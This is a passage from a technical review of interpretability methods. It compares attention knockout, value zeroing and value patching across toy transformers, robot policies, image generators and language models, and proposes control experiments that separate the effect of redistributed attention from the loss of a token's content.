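| Source's value from another sequence | 0.10 | 1.95 |
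| Ordinary token's value from another sequence | 0.26 | 2.01 |
| Zeroing an ordinary token's value | 0.055 | 0.049 |

In both layers, value zeroing and knockout raise the error far more than zeroing an ordinary token's value does. The two edits raise it by different amounts, however, and the reasons for this differ between the layers.

A model that copied every token and added nothing would have an error of about 1, because the squared entries of the inputs average 1 and the rotation preserves length. Zeroing the source's value produces errors three to four times as large, so it must do more than remove the source's content. Other parts of the model probably compensate for something the head normally adds, and this compensation itself causes error when the head adds almost nothing.

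Adding the wrong token's content should produce an error of about 2, half from the missing content and half from the wrong content. The layer 2 knockout comes fairly close to this. After the knockout, the head outputs $m$. If most of the freed attention goes to the token with the next-highest score, $m$ is close to that token's value, and layer 2 probably broadcasts that token's content at nearly full strength.

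Using values from other sequences in layer 1 does little harm, even when they come from ordinary tokens. Whatever the rest of the model needs from this layer must therefore be largely common to all the values. The mean $m$ preserves a common component, which a zero vector removes. This would explain why zeroing raised the error eight times as much as the knockout did.

A researcher looking for the layer that delivers the source's content would choose layer 1 based on zeroing and layer 2 based on knockout, because each removal does more damage in that layer than in the other. The two removals still lead to the same verdict about each layer on its own. Neither can show which layer delivers the content, because the error rises whether the model loses the content itself or something else it needs to process that content.

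Donor values can show whether a layer delivers the source's content, because they should produce a specific wrong answer if it does. Replacing the source's value in that layer with its value from a second sequence should make every token add the second sequence's content. Fesser and colleagues therefore also measured the error against the answer that this content would produce. Patching layer 2 reduced that error from 1.91 to 0.23, and the average change in the output had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the predicted direction. Patching layer 1 reduced the error only to 1.87, with a cosine similarity of 0.16.

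Patching in an ordinary token's value is a good control for this test. In layer 2, it changed the output about as much as patching in the donor source's value, so the size of the change could not have distinguished the two patches. But the ordinary token's value raised the error against the donor's answer to 2.12.

The researchers also checked that the donor test gives a negative result when attention does not carry the content. They trained another version with a separate pathway for shared information and a penalty on attention for adding the same vector to every token. In this version, removing the whole attention output in layer 2 left the error at 0.365, while removing that layer's separate pathway raised it to 1.65. Patching donor values into layer 2's attention no longer moved the output toward the donor's content.

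The task determines what the model must compute but not which layer computes it. In another solution to the same task, layer 1 performed the broadcast and each token in layer 2 attended mostly to itself. The finding about layer 2 therefore comes from the donor test, not from the task's design.

### The same edits in pretrained image models

Fesser and colleagues' tests on sinks in pretrained vision transformers allow the same comparison. These scores are based on whether they described each change in the final representations as small or substantial.

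| Type of sink | Value zeroing | Attention knockout | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-zero value | Little change | Substantial change | Disagreement |
| Value of ordinary length | Substantial change | Substantial change | Agreement |

The pattern matches the two small models, but it partly follows from how the researchers sorted the sinks. They sorted them by the length of the value vector, and zeroing a very short vector can make only a small immediate change. The more informative results are that later layers did not amplify this change and that the knockout disrupted the representations.

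Among sinks with values of ordinary length, one image's sink value could largely replace another's. This is closer to layer 1 of the broadcast model than to layer 2. In layer 1, zeroing the source's value did great damage, but replacing it with the source's value from another sequence did almost none. A large effect from both removals therefore does not show that a sink carries information about the particular image.

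No one designed the internal computation of these models or of the robot policy that Zheng and colleagues tested. The edits can show which changes affect the representations, but there is no known right answer to check their results against.

### Masking a connection and patching what it carries

A knockout removes everything that a token supplies over a connection, while a patch can change just one part of it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used both on transformers that they had trained to do arithmetic. The prompt gives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and the model must write the digit at that position when $N$ is written in base $B$. The number 100 is 202 in base 7, for example, so the answer for position 2 is 2. The formula is

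$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

Three copies of a 10-layer model averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases held out from training. Simple linear readouts could recover both $B^D$ and the quotient $N/B^D$ from the vector at the token for $D$. These readouts are consistent with the model computing the quotient at this token and passing it to the answer, but they don't show that it does.

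Darade and Thorat tested the connection by blocking attention from the answer positions to the token for $D$. They set the logits to −1,000,000,000 before the softmax, so the remaining weights grew. Blocking the connection in every layer reduced accuracy to 32%. In these prompts the token for $D$ comes immediately before the answer, so no other token can relay its content once the direct connection is blocked. Most combinations of number and base allow three or four digit positions, so a model could achieve roughly 32% by guessing the position. Losing $D$ is therefore enough to explain the drop, without any contribution from redistribution.

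The partial masks show that the early layers matter most. Blocking layer 0 alone had no effect, but blocking layers 0 and 1 reduced accuracy to 73%. Blocking layers 2 to 9 left accuracy at 91%, and also blocking layer 1 reduced it to 35%. Redistribution could explain some of the drop in accuracy from the partial masks, since the model can still read $D$ in the unblocked layers. Value zeroing in the same layers would help measure how much, but the researchers did not run it.

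The masks show that the answer depends on the connection, but they don't show whether the connection carries $D$ or the quotient. To find out, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values that the answer positions read from the token for $D$ in every layer. Each replacement came from a second prompt that differed in only one of the three inputs and had a different answer.

| Input that differed in the second prompt | Original answer | Second prompt's answer |
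|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

Changing $N$ or $B$ never changed the answer, though it should have if the connection had carried a quotient that the model used. The token's vector contains information about the quotient, but the answer positions use only what the token supplies about $D$.

The masks and the patches both make the original answer much less common when the second prompt has a different $D$. When it has a different $N$ or $B$, the full mask reduces accuracy but the patch changes nothing, because the mask removes $D$ along with everything else, while these patches leave $D$ as it was.

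Patching layer 1 alone produced the original answer less often than masking layers 0 and 1 did. Only 25% of the patched outputs matched the original answer, while 68% matched the second prompt's answer. Later layers can still supply the correct $D$ after the mask, but the patch introduces a wrong $D$ that interferes with the correct one. Across the three models, the second prompt's answer appeared in 43% to 81% of cases.

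These edits are not value patches in the strict sense, because they also replace the key. A new key changes the blocked token's logit and therefore its weight, from $a$ to some $a'$, and the softmax rescales all the other weights. The head's output changes by

$$a'v^{\text{new}} - av + (a - a')\,m,$$

where the last term is redistribution. This makes the results for $N$ and $B$ stronger, because the answer stayed the same even though both the content and the weights were free to change.

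The result for $D$ is harder to attribute. The new $D$ may have affected the answer through the value, through the amount of attention the token received, or both. Replacing the values while keeping the original keys, and then the keys while keeping the original values, would help separate these routes.

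## Comparing the two edits in large pretrained models

Fesser and colleagues tested both edits on pretrained image models. Two other studies tested them on large pretrained models, one on robot policies and one on image generators. Together they allow five comparisons. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals.

| Model and blocked token | Outcome | Value zeroing | Attention knockout | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
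| π0.5 robot policy, start-of-text token | Success rate | +13.2 points (7.0 to 19.4) | +3.6 points (−1.5 to 8.7) | Disagreement |
| π0.5, start-of-text token | Planned actions | Large change | Small change | Agreement |
| π0.5, first and last action tokens | Success rate | +2.8 points (−2.7 to 8.3) | +3.2 points (−1.5 to 7.9) | Agreement |
| SmolVLA robot policy, robot-state token | Planned actions | Strong change | Strong change | Agreement |
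| Stable Diffusion 3, sink token | Match between image and prompt | No clear change | No clear change | Agreement |

Four agreements out of five is weaker support for treating the edits as interchangeable than it sounds, because in two of the four neither edit had a clear effect, and in another of the four one edit's effect was more than six times as large as the other's.

### The start-of-text token in a robot policy

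Zheng and colleagues ran most of their tests on π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. Its 18-layer action component starts from random noise and refines it into 50 planned actions over ten steps. At each step, the action tokens attend to one another and to a prefix of the start-of-text token, the image tokens and the instruction. They ran the trials in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, with 50 attempts at each of five tasks, such as closing a fridge or turning on a microwave.

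The start-of-text token looks like a typical sink. In 12 of the 18 layers, it received more attention than the image tokens or the instruction tokens. The gap was widest in the second layer, where it received 78% of the attention and the instruction tokens received 11%. Its value vector there had a length of 0.73, compared with a median of 6.19 for the instruction tokens.

A short value vector can still make a noticeable contribution if it gets enough attention. Multiplying attention weight by vector length gives about 0.57 for the start-of-text token in that layer and at most about 0.69 for the whole instruction. These figures are rough because they are products of averages, but they suggest that the token was contributing.

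The researchers measured each edit's effect on the planned actions from 15 starting situations, using the same images and the same initial noise with and without the edit. They then ran 250 full trials per edit.

| Edit to the start-of-text token | Median change in planned actions | Successes out of 250 | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 107 | |
| Value zeroing | 0.238 | 140 | +13.2 points |
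| Attention knockout | 0.036 | 116 | +3.6 points |
| Value from another observation | 0.003 | 107 | 0.0 points |

Value zeroing changed the planned actions more than the knockout did in all 15 situations. In a separate set of 24 tests, starting from different random noise with no edit changed the plan by 0.333. Zeroing changed it by 0.235, about 70% as much, and the knockout changed it by 0.039, about 12% as much.

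This is the opposite of the result in Fesser and colleagues' do-nothing model, where knocking out the sink caused damage and zeroing its value had almost no effect. High attention and a short value vector are therefore not enough to predict which edit will have the larger effect.

Replacing the token's value with one from another observation changed almost nothing, whether the researchers replaced its direction, its length or both. This helps explain why zeroing had such a large effect. The policy needs some value at this position, but nearly the same value works for every observation. Zheng and colleagues describe this value as an approximately shared bias, a nearly constant term that the attention layers add whatever the robot sees.

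The difference in success rates is less certain than the difference in planned actions. Zeroing produced 24 more successes than the knockout, a difference of 9.6 percentage points, but the paper does not report a direct test of this difference. Treating the two sets of trials as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 18.3 points. Both sets used the same 250 starting conditions, so a paired analysis would probably give a narrower interval.

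The donor value barely altered the robot's plans, yet it turned 17 successes into failures and 17 failures into successes. Small numerical differences can evidently decide whether an attempt succeeds. The knockout and value zeroing also each turned 17 successes into failures, but the knockout turned 26 failures into successes, while zeroing turned 50.

### Why compensation by other tokens does not explain the gap

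Redistribution is an obvious explanation for the knockout's smaller effect on the plan. The extra contribution from the other tokens might closely match the one that was lost, whereas nothing would replace the lost contribution after value zeroing.

Zheng and colleagues tested this explanation by calculating each edit's immediate effect on the attention output. That effect is $-B$ for zeroing and $C-B$ for a knockout, where $B$ is the blocked token's contribution and $C$ is what renormalization adds. If the other tokens almost fully made up for the loss, $C-B$ would be close to zero.

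The average length of $C-B$ was 5.67, while that of $B$ was 2.96, so knockout changed the attention output almost twice as much as zeroing did. These averages imply that $C$ had an average length of at least 2.71. Redistribution therefore added a vector about as large as the one removed, or larger, and this vector did not cancel the loss.

This rules out near-complete compensation on average, although the other tokens may compensate well in particular layers or for particular queries. The researchers excluded about half of the queries in the second layer, and including them would probably strengthen the conclusion. The token's value vector in that layer is much shorter than most others, so a knockout there replaces a small vector with an average of larger ones.

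The final plan still changed much less after the knockout, and Zheng and colleagues do not know why. They calculated the immediate effects from an unedited run, so the figures do not show how later layers and the ten refinement steps amplify or shrink each change.

Zeroing may remove nearly the same vector from every action token, which would make its effects accumulate in one direction. The knockout's changes depend on where each token was attending, so they may partly cancel. Zeroing did have a more systematic effect on the plan. It increased the spread of the 50 actions around their average by 38%, while the knockout left the spread at 98.7% of normal. Measuring how each edit's effect grows or shrinks from layer to layer would test this explanation, but the paper does not include that measurement.

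### A second run with a smaller gain

The researchers repeated the zeroing test, without a knockout, and added a setting that halved the token's value. Success rose from 114 to 129 out of 250 after zeroing, a gain of 6.0 percentage points, and to 128 after halving. The 95% interval for the gain from zeroing was 0.2 to 11.8 points, but an exact test gave a p-value of 0.058, so this run alone is borderline evidence.

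The difference between gains of 13.2 and 6.0 points may come partly from run-to-run variation. The two unedited runs had different outcomes in 27 of the 250 trials, and the two zeroing runs differed in 39. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether such variation could explain the whole difference.

The smaller gain from zeroing, 6 points, weakens the one disagreement in the table because it is not far from the knockout's 3.6 points. The two figures come from different runs, though, so the difference between them also includes variation between runs. The planned actions are stronger evidence that the edits differ, because the gap there was large and consistent.

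Five related tasks, such as opening the fridge instead of closing it, provide better evidence that zeroing itself raises the success rate. The number of successes rose from 99 to 118 out of 250. Zeroing turned 25 failures into successes and only 6 successes into failures.

It is less clear why removing part of a trained model's computation would help. In trials that succeeded both with and without the edit, zeroing shortened the average attempt from 443 to 393 simulation steps on the original tasks and from 334 to 280 on the related ones. Every attempt has a time limit, so the robot may succeed more often because it moves faster. Scaling the token's value affects the size of the actions in this version of the model, but the same relation did not appear in a second version. Zheng and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

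### The first and last action tokens

For the first and last of the 50 action tokens, the two edits produced nearly the same success rate. The model succeeded in 113 of 250 trials without either edit, 121 with the knockout, and 120 with value zeroing. The difference between the two edits was not statistically significant (p = 1.0).

Both intervals include zero, so the study did not detect an effect of either edit. Both also include a gain of about 8 points, and results on individual tasks changed by between −8 and +10 points. Because 250 trials were too few to detect any effect there may have been, the agreement between the two results does not show that the edits do the same thing inside the model.

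The robot carries out five actions before replanning. Zeroing changed these actions by an average of 0.021, and the knockout changed them by 0.011. Compensation is more plausible here than for the start-of-text token, because the action tokens may have similar value vectors. This is a guess, since the researchers measured local compensation only for the start-of-text token.

When the researchers replaced two values near the start of the plan, success fell by 25 to 28 points, which shows that the experiment could detect a harmful edit. On the task of moving an object from the counter to a cabinet, successes fell from 34 to 1. The size of the change to the robot's actions does not explain the overall drop. Two of the three donors for the first and last tokens changed the executed actions more than twice as much, yet lowered success by only 3 to 7 points.

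Zheng and colleagues edited the tokens near the start of the plan only by replacement. Testing knockout and value zeroing on these tokens would have given a more useful comparison of the two edits, because these tokens clearly affect the robot's success.

SmolVLA, another robot policy, has no start-of-text token. The token in its prefix that receives the most attention encodes the robot's current physical state. In a smaller test, knocking out this token and zeroing its value each changed the planned actions strongly. Replacing its value with one from another example also changed them strongly, about as much as new random noise did. This token therefore carries information specific to the situation, unlike the start-of-text token in π0.5. The test used only eight combinations of artificial observations and noise, and no full trials.

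### Sinks in image generators

Stable Diffusion 3 generates an image by gradually removing noise, and its attention layers process image tokens and prompt tokens together. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* tests whether the model needs its attention sinks. The sinks' positions change during generation, so the researchers identified the sink separately in each head and at each step, as the token that received the most attention. In layer 12, where attention was most concentrated, that token received about 9.5% of the attention.

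The main experiment used knockout on 553 prompts. The researchers used CLIP-T, which compares numerical representations of the text and the image, to score how well each image matched its prompt. Knocking out the top token in layer 12 changed the score by −0.0005, with a 95% interval of −0.0017 to 0.0007. The researchers had decided to treat changes smaller than 0.002 as unimportant, so this is good evidence that the knockout left text alignment intact.

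The evidence for value edits is much more limited, because the researchers tested value zeroing and their other replacements on only 32 prompts. They report that CLIP-T scores stayed flat and every interval included zero, but they don't give the individual figures. For a full knockout on the same number of prompts, the interval ran from −0.0034 to 0.0025, which extends past their own margin in both directions. If the value edits had similar uncertainty, this test could not rule out a change that the researchers would consider important.

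The value edits may also have missed the real sinks. To check the edits in this smaller experiment, the researchers measured attention to the first token, which was the most attended token less than 0.2% of the time. If the value edits also targeted the first token, they would show little about the tokens that receive the most attention. The comparison still counts as a weak agreement.

The images changed, although their text alignment did not. The researchers measured the change with LPIPS, which scores how different two images look, with zero meaning identical. In a test on 64 prompts, they knocked out the same token in every head of layer 12. The score was 0.347 for the most attended token and 0.053 for a randomly chosen one, a ratio of about 6.5. When they knocked out five tokens, the scores were 0.436 and 0.104, so the ratio fell to about 4.2, although the absolute gap grew slightly.

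All the visual results come from knockouts. The paper gives no LPIPS score for any value edit, so there is no way to tell whether the images changed because they lost the sink's content or because the other tokens received more attention. The quality results also come only from knockouts. When the researchers knocked out 10 or 50 tokens, a model trained to predict human preferences scored the images lower than after random knockouts of the same number of tokens. They did not repeat that test with value zeroing.

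The paper concludes that sinks are unnecessary for text alignment "across intervention types", among other conditions. That is reasonable for CLIP-T, with the reservations above, but the claim should not be extended to how the images look. The knockouts changed the images' appearance a great deal, and nobody measured how the value edits affected it. Measuring LPIPS after zeroing the values of the same tokens would be a simple and informative addition.

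### The first token in language models

The usual attention sink in language models is the first token. Some studies zero its value and others remove the token, but none does both in the same model. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* reports results on nine benchmarks after zeroing the first token's value in two versions of Qwen3.

| Model and heads edited | MMLU | HellaSwag | BoolQ | GSM8K | Average of nine |
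|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 75.4 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 87.6 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, all heads | 50.3 | 61.0 | 76.5 | 87.6 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, strong-sink heads only | 75.5 | 76.3 | 86.9 | 87.9 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, none | 79.1 | 78.8 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, all heads | 74.7 | 75.8 | 87.3 | 81.7 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, strong-sink heads only | 79.1 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 81.8 | 67.1 |

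The paper calls the loss from zeroing the value in every head negligible. That is fair for the 14-billion-parameter model's average score, but not for the smaller model, which lost 25 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Almost all of the smaller model's decline came from MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions). Its score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, did not change.

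The results for strong-sink heads, which give the first token more than 75% of their attention on average, support the paper's main argument better. Zeroing the first token's value in these heads had almost no effect on the benchmarks. The damage to Qwen3-8B must therefore involve heads with weaker sinks, where the first token's value vector may be longer and carry something the model uses. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen models do not begin every text with a special marker, so the first token can be an ordinary part of the prompt.

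The timing of the edit could also matter, because the researchers zeroed the first token's value after the model had cached its keys and values. If the cache already covered the whole prompt, the other prompt tokens had used that value before the edit, and only later tokens lost it. The test would then underestimate the effect of zeroing the value from the start.

Researchers studying removal have mostly deleted the token from the input. Barbero and colleagues did this with models of about 120 million parameters. In models trained with the start-of-text marker always first, deleting it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56 and reduced the share of heads with a sink at the first position from 91% to 0.05%. In models trained without the marker fixed in that position, leaving it out raised the loss only from 2.69 to 2.70, and a sink formed at whichever token came first.

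Released models also differ in whether they keep their sinks without the marker. When Peng and colleagues left it out in Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose only from 2.66 to 2.79. The first two layers had weaker sinks than usual, but from the third layer onward about 95% of heads had a sink at the new first token, the same share as before. In Mistral-7B, the share fell from 87% to 2%, yet the loss dropped slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. These texts were at most 64 tokens long, while Barbero and colleagues used texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens. A sink may matter more in a long text, where a head without one would have to spread its attention over many more tokens.

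The new sink in Llama forms because the first position can attend only to itself, so its attention output never mixes different tokens. Peng and colleagues found that the early MLPs amplify this distinctive signal into a large vector with a fixed direction. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) provides further evidence that position matters. Swapping the marker in Llama-2-7B with the token at position 16 lowered the paper's measure of the sink at the first position only from 0.93 to 0.92. The marker also attracted a sink at its new location.

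Deleting the first token is therefore a poor substitute for knocking it out. After the deletion, another token in Llama becomes the attention sink, whereas knocking out the first position at every layer would stop later tokens from using that position as a sink.

Geva and colleagues and Endy and colleagues both found that knocking out the first position impaired GPT-2, which suggests a real effect. Barbero and colleagues cite a related finding by Xiao and colleagues that models attending only to a moving window of recent tokens maintained their performance only if the first few tokens stayed visible. Dropping a token from the window has the same effect as knocking it out for every later query, because its key leaves the softmax.

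Zeroing was harmless in Qwen3's strong-sink heads, while knockouts were harmful in GPT-2. This resembles the disagreement between the two edits in the do-nothing model, but the results can't be compared directly because the models, tasks and selection of heads all differ. Knocking out the first token in the same Qwen3 heads and rerunning the nine benchmarks would allow a direct comparison.

### Swapping weights and values between two prompts

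*When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* uses a different method to separate the effects of attention weights and values in language models. The researchers gave models a set of instructions, called a skill, and a retrieved document. In one example, the skill requires vegan cooking and the document is a tiramisu recipe with eggs and mascarpone. Across nine models, 78.2% of answers were valid when the document repeated the skill's requirements, compared with 25.7% when it conflicted with them.

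To find out how the conflicting document influenced the answer, the researchers ran four open models on matched pairs of prompts, one with a supportive document and the other with a conflicting one. They then reran the conflicting prompt and, at an early step in the answer, replaced the attention weights, the value vectors or both with those from the supportive run. They measured how far each replacement shifted the model's preference toward valid answers, in log probability.

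| Model | Both replaced | Values only | Weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.367 | 0.934 (68%) | 0.207 (15%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.175 | 1.472 (68%) | 0.265 (12%) |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.322 | 0.857 (65%) | 0.160 (12%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.694 | 1.400 (83%) | 0.144 (9%) |

Replacing the values alone recovered most of the effect, and replacing the weights alone recovered little. The two percentages add up to less than 100 because some of the effect requires both changes. If $\alpha$ and $v$ come from the conflicting run and $\alpha'$ and $v'$ from the supportive one, a token's contribution changes by

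$$\alpha'v' - \alpha v = \alpha(v'-v) + (\alpha'-\alpha)v + (\alpha'-\alpha)(v'-v).$$

The first term is the effect of changing the values alone, and the second is the effect of changing the weights alone. The third appears only when both change, because it comes from the supportive run attending more to some tokens that also carry different content. In the table, about 9 to 23% of the total remains after subtracting the two separate effects. This remainder matches the third term only approximately, because later layers do not respond to these changes in strict proportion.

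These percentages are shares of attention's contribution, which is only part of the difference between the two runs. In Gemma-3-12B, replacing the entire residual-stream vector at the same step shifted the preference by 4.963, more than twice as much as replacing both parts of the attention.

The result also held for complete answers. When the researchers intervened on the values and let the model continue writing, the rate of valid answers rose by 5.9 percentage points in Llama-3-8B and 5.5 in Qwen3-14B. Matched random changes had almost no effect.

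Replacing only the values is a form of value patching. Replacing only the weights differs from a knockout because the new weights come from a normal run on a similar prompt, so they still sum to one and no token loses its connection. A knockout can also change a head's weights much more than switching between two similar prompts does. The study therefore gives good evidence that the conflicting document acts mainly through the content of the values, but it can't show how often knockout and value zeroing would disagree. This comparison is also unscored.

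### Ordinary words in language models

No published study seems to have run both edits on ordinary words in a large language model and compared their effects on the same outcome. This gap matters because claims about how language models use information usually concern ordinary words, such as the company's name in "Beats Music is owned by". Existing comparisons mostly involve sinks, where the algebra gives the most reason to expect different results, so they may overstate how often the edits' results would differ for a word that receives, say, 5% of the attention.

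Recent studies generally use a single edit, and some use one that differs from both standard knockout and value zeroing. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) restricts attention to the first token and the current one, which amounts to knocking out all the others. The researchers keep the first token so that the model continues to work fairly normally. In a head with a strong sink, the result comes close to value zeroing, because the first token takes most of the freed attention.

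*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses the name "attention knockout" for an edit that sets both the keys and the values of the trigger words to zero. As in the earlier example of zeroing the whole input vector for "cat", a word with a zero key still receives attention. A word whose logit had been −3 would gain attention, because its logit would rise to 0 and its exponential from 0.05 to 1. The word adds no content because its value is also zero, but the attention weights on the other words may grow or shrink, depending on the zeroed word's original logit.

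Studies of models that combine text and images have a similar gap. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) uses a standard knockout to cut connections from later text to the image tokens, and states that the remaining weights are renormalized. *Back to the Question* (2026) uses knockouts in the middle layers to block the tokens of distracting images, then counts how many wrong answers become correct. It describes all other attention connections as unchanged, although their weights grow.

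That growth could explain some of the corrected answers, because the question and the relevant image also get more attention. If zeroing the distractors' values corrected as many answers as the knockout did, the distracting content would be the more likely cause of the original errors.

*VLA-Trace* (2026) applies knockouts to robot policies that include π0.5, for example by blocking the action tokens from attending to the instruction. Zheng and colleagues' measurements can be used to estimate roughly where the freed attention would go. In the second layer, the start-of-text token gets 78% of the attention and the instruction gets 11%, so the proportional rule would send about 88% of the freed attention to the start-of-text token. Its value vector is very short in that layer, so the knockout there should behave much like value zeroing. The two edits could differ more in layers where the start-of-text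 token gets less attention or has a longer value vector.

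## Testing whether redistribution produced the effect

Running both edits on the same examples has four possible outcomes. Each one narrows down the explanation without settling it.

| Knockout | Value zeroing | What this suggests | What it does not prove | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the result | Changes the result | The model uses the token's contribution | That the model uses content specific to this text | Patch in values from a different input |
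| Changes the result | No change | The larger weights on other tokens caused the change | That the token's content is unimportant in other layers | Enlarge the other contributions without removing the token's |
| No change | Changes the result | Other tokens supply a substitute, or the zero vector did harm | Which of these happened | Replace the value with a typical one instead of zero |
| No change | No change | The model can manage without this connection | That the token is irrelevant | Block more layers and check for self-repair |

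Placing a result in either of the two middle rows requires comparing the edits directly. Suppose a knockout lowers accuracy by 6 points, with a 95% interval of 1 to 11, and value zeroing lowers it by 4 points, with an interval of −1 to 9. Only the first interval excludes zero, but the estimates are 2 points apart, so this is not good evidence that the edits have different effects. The researcher should calculate the difference between the two edits on each example and report an interval for the average difference.

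### Controlling where the freed attention goes

Replacing the blocked value with $m$, the mean of the remaining values, reproduces the knockout, so it cannot serve as a control for redistribution. A scaled version can. Replacing the blocked value with $tm$ gives the head output

$$(1-a+ta)\,m,$$

which is value zeroing at $t=0$ and knockout at $t=1$. The blocked token's content is absent throughout, so any change in the answer as $t$ rises comes from redistribution.

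Another useful run keeps the blocked token's contribution and enlarges all the others as a knockout would. This completes a set of four.

| | Other contributions unchanged | Other contributions enlarged |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked contribution kept | $av+(1-a)m$ (no edit) | $av+m$ (redistribution only) |
| Blocked contribution removed | $(1-a)m$ (value zeroing) | $m$ (knockout) |

In the earlier sink example, value zeroing changed the head's output by 0.08 and the knockout changed it by 0.66. Redistribution alone would change it by 0.72. If redistribution alone also damages the model's answer about as much as the knockout does, the loss of the token's content is not needed to explain the damage.

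A drawback of the redistribution-only run is that its weights add up to $1+a$, whereas softmax weights add up to 1. The separate effects of the two changes on the answer also need not add up to their combined effect, because later layers can respond differently to both changes together than to each one alone.

The researcher can also move the blocked token's attention to a sink with a near-zero value, so that the weights still sum to one and no ordinary token gains attention. The head's output is then $(1-a)m + av_{\text{sink}}$, which is close to the result of value zeroing. If this edit and value zeroing both leave the answer unchanged but a knockout changes it, redistribution to ordinary tokens is the likely cause.

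Penzai, a software library for editing neural networks, has a component called *KnockOutAttentionHeads* that redirects a whole head's attention to the first token. It acts after the softmax and moves all of the head's attention, or only a fraction if the user chooses a setting between 0 and 1. The documentation warns that this may work less well for heads that never attend to the first token. Because the edit removes everything the head normally reads, it tests the whole head rather than a single connection. To test one connection, a researcher would have to move only the blocked token's share of the attention.

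The value vector of the token that receives the blocked attention needs checking in every edited head. In models with a learned sink logit, the first token may be a poor choice of recipient. Wang found that adding this logit to a model with 124 million parameters reduced the first token's share of attention from 6.0% to 0.5%. The relative length of the token's value vector rose from 0.42 to 0.99, so attention sent there would add ordinary content to the output.

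Weakening the connection by degrees can also separate the two causes, but only if the researcher weakens it in two ways. Adding $\log\eta$ to the logit reduces the token's contribution and enlarges the others at the same time, so a smooth decline in accuracy fits either explanation. Multiplying the value by $g$ reduces the contribution and leaves the others alone. The two edits keep the same fraction $g$ of the token's contribution when

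$$\eta = \frac{g(1-a)}{1-ga}.$$

If the token has 80% of the attention and the researcher wants to keep half of its contribution, $\eta$ is about 0.17. The logit edit then triples the weights of the other tokens, while the value edit leaves them as they were. Any difference between the results comes from redistribution, although the two edits match the token's contribution exactly only in the first edited layer.

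### Blocking other tokens and connections

A common control is to block random tokens in the same layers. If this does as much damage as blocking the chosen token, the damage may have little to do with that token. The comparison is informative about redistribution only if the random tokens receive the same total attention weight as the chosen token, since that weight determines how much attention the knockout redistributes.

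Many studies match the number of tokens instead, as *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* did when it compared sinks with random tokens. The sink in layer 12 had about 9.5% of the attention. The model attends over more than 4,200 tokens, so a random token would have about 0.02% on average. Knocking out the sink therefore freed roughly 400 times as much attention, which may explain much of the difference in how far the images changed.

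*Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* (2026) shows how much the choice of control can matter. It blocked attention between paragraphs to a set of "hub" tokens and compared the result with two random controls. The first blocked the same number of random tokens and barely changed the outcome. The second blocked random tokens that accounted for the same number of connections between paragraphs, and it changed the outcome substantially in every collection of texts. The first control alone would have made the hub tokens seem special, but much of the effect came from the number of connections cut.

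Matching the attention weight also has limits. If the chosen token has more than half of a head's attention, the other tokens together have less, so no set of them can match it. A set that matches in one head usually won't match in another. The chosen token also stays visible in the control run and gains attention there. If "Beats Music" and a set of random words each have 20% of the attention, blocking the random words raises "Beats Music" to 25%. That increase could make the correct answer more likely and hide damage from the other enlarged weights.

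As a control, researchers can also block a different kind of connection in the same layers, such as attention to the question instead of to an answer option. This tests whether any large disturbance in those layers would produce the same result. The control is most convincing when it frees at least as much attention as the main edit. But the freed attention may go to different tokens in the two runs, so a control with no effect does not rule out redistribution as the cause of the main edit's effect.

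### Freezing later attention weights

Repeating an edit with the later attention weights frozen shows how much of its effect depends on changes in where later heads attend. If the edit covers several layers, each edited layer can also use its recorded weights. For a knockout, the blocked weight is still set to zero and the others are rescaled.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) used freezing to study a related edit, which copies all or part of a token's residual-stream vector from one input to another. They tested 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small language models. When they froze the later weights, copying the whole vector kept 90% of its total effect, while copying only a direction they had trained to change the answer kept 61%.

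The share varied widely between locations. In a movie review, a trained patch at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer by 0.86 times the effect of changing the whole input, but only 0.09 times that effect with attention frozen. At the last word, freezing made no difference, because the model reads its answer from that position. These figures apply to patches of the residual stream, so they do not predict how much of a knockout's effect would survive freezing.

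Freezing later attention weights does not undo the redistribution in the edited layer. If a knockout effect survives freezing, it could still come from the larger contributions of other tokens, which reach the answer through values and MLPs. An effect that disappears under freezing could still have come from the blocked token's content, because that content can influence where later heads attend. The test is therefore most useful when the researcher applies it to both knockout and value zeroing. If their effects differ only when later attention is free to change, the difference depends on where the later heads attend.

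### Self-repair

Later layers can compensate for a removed part, so the answer changes less than it otherwise would. Researchers call this self-repair, and it can make a connection look unimportant under both edits.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured self-repair in GPT-2 small with sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads normally help the model choose "Mary". Removing all three reduced the logit difference between the correct and the competing name only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads raised their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backup heads' outputs at their normal values, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

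That last step gives a direct measure of the repair that a later component $u$ carries out:

$$\text{repair}(u) = \text{result after the edit} - \text{result after the edit with } u \text{ frozen}.$$

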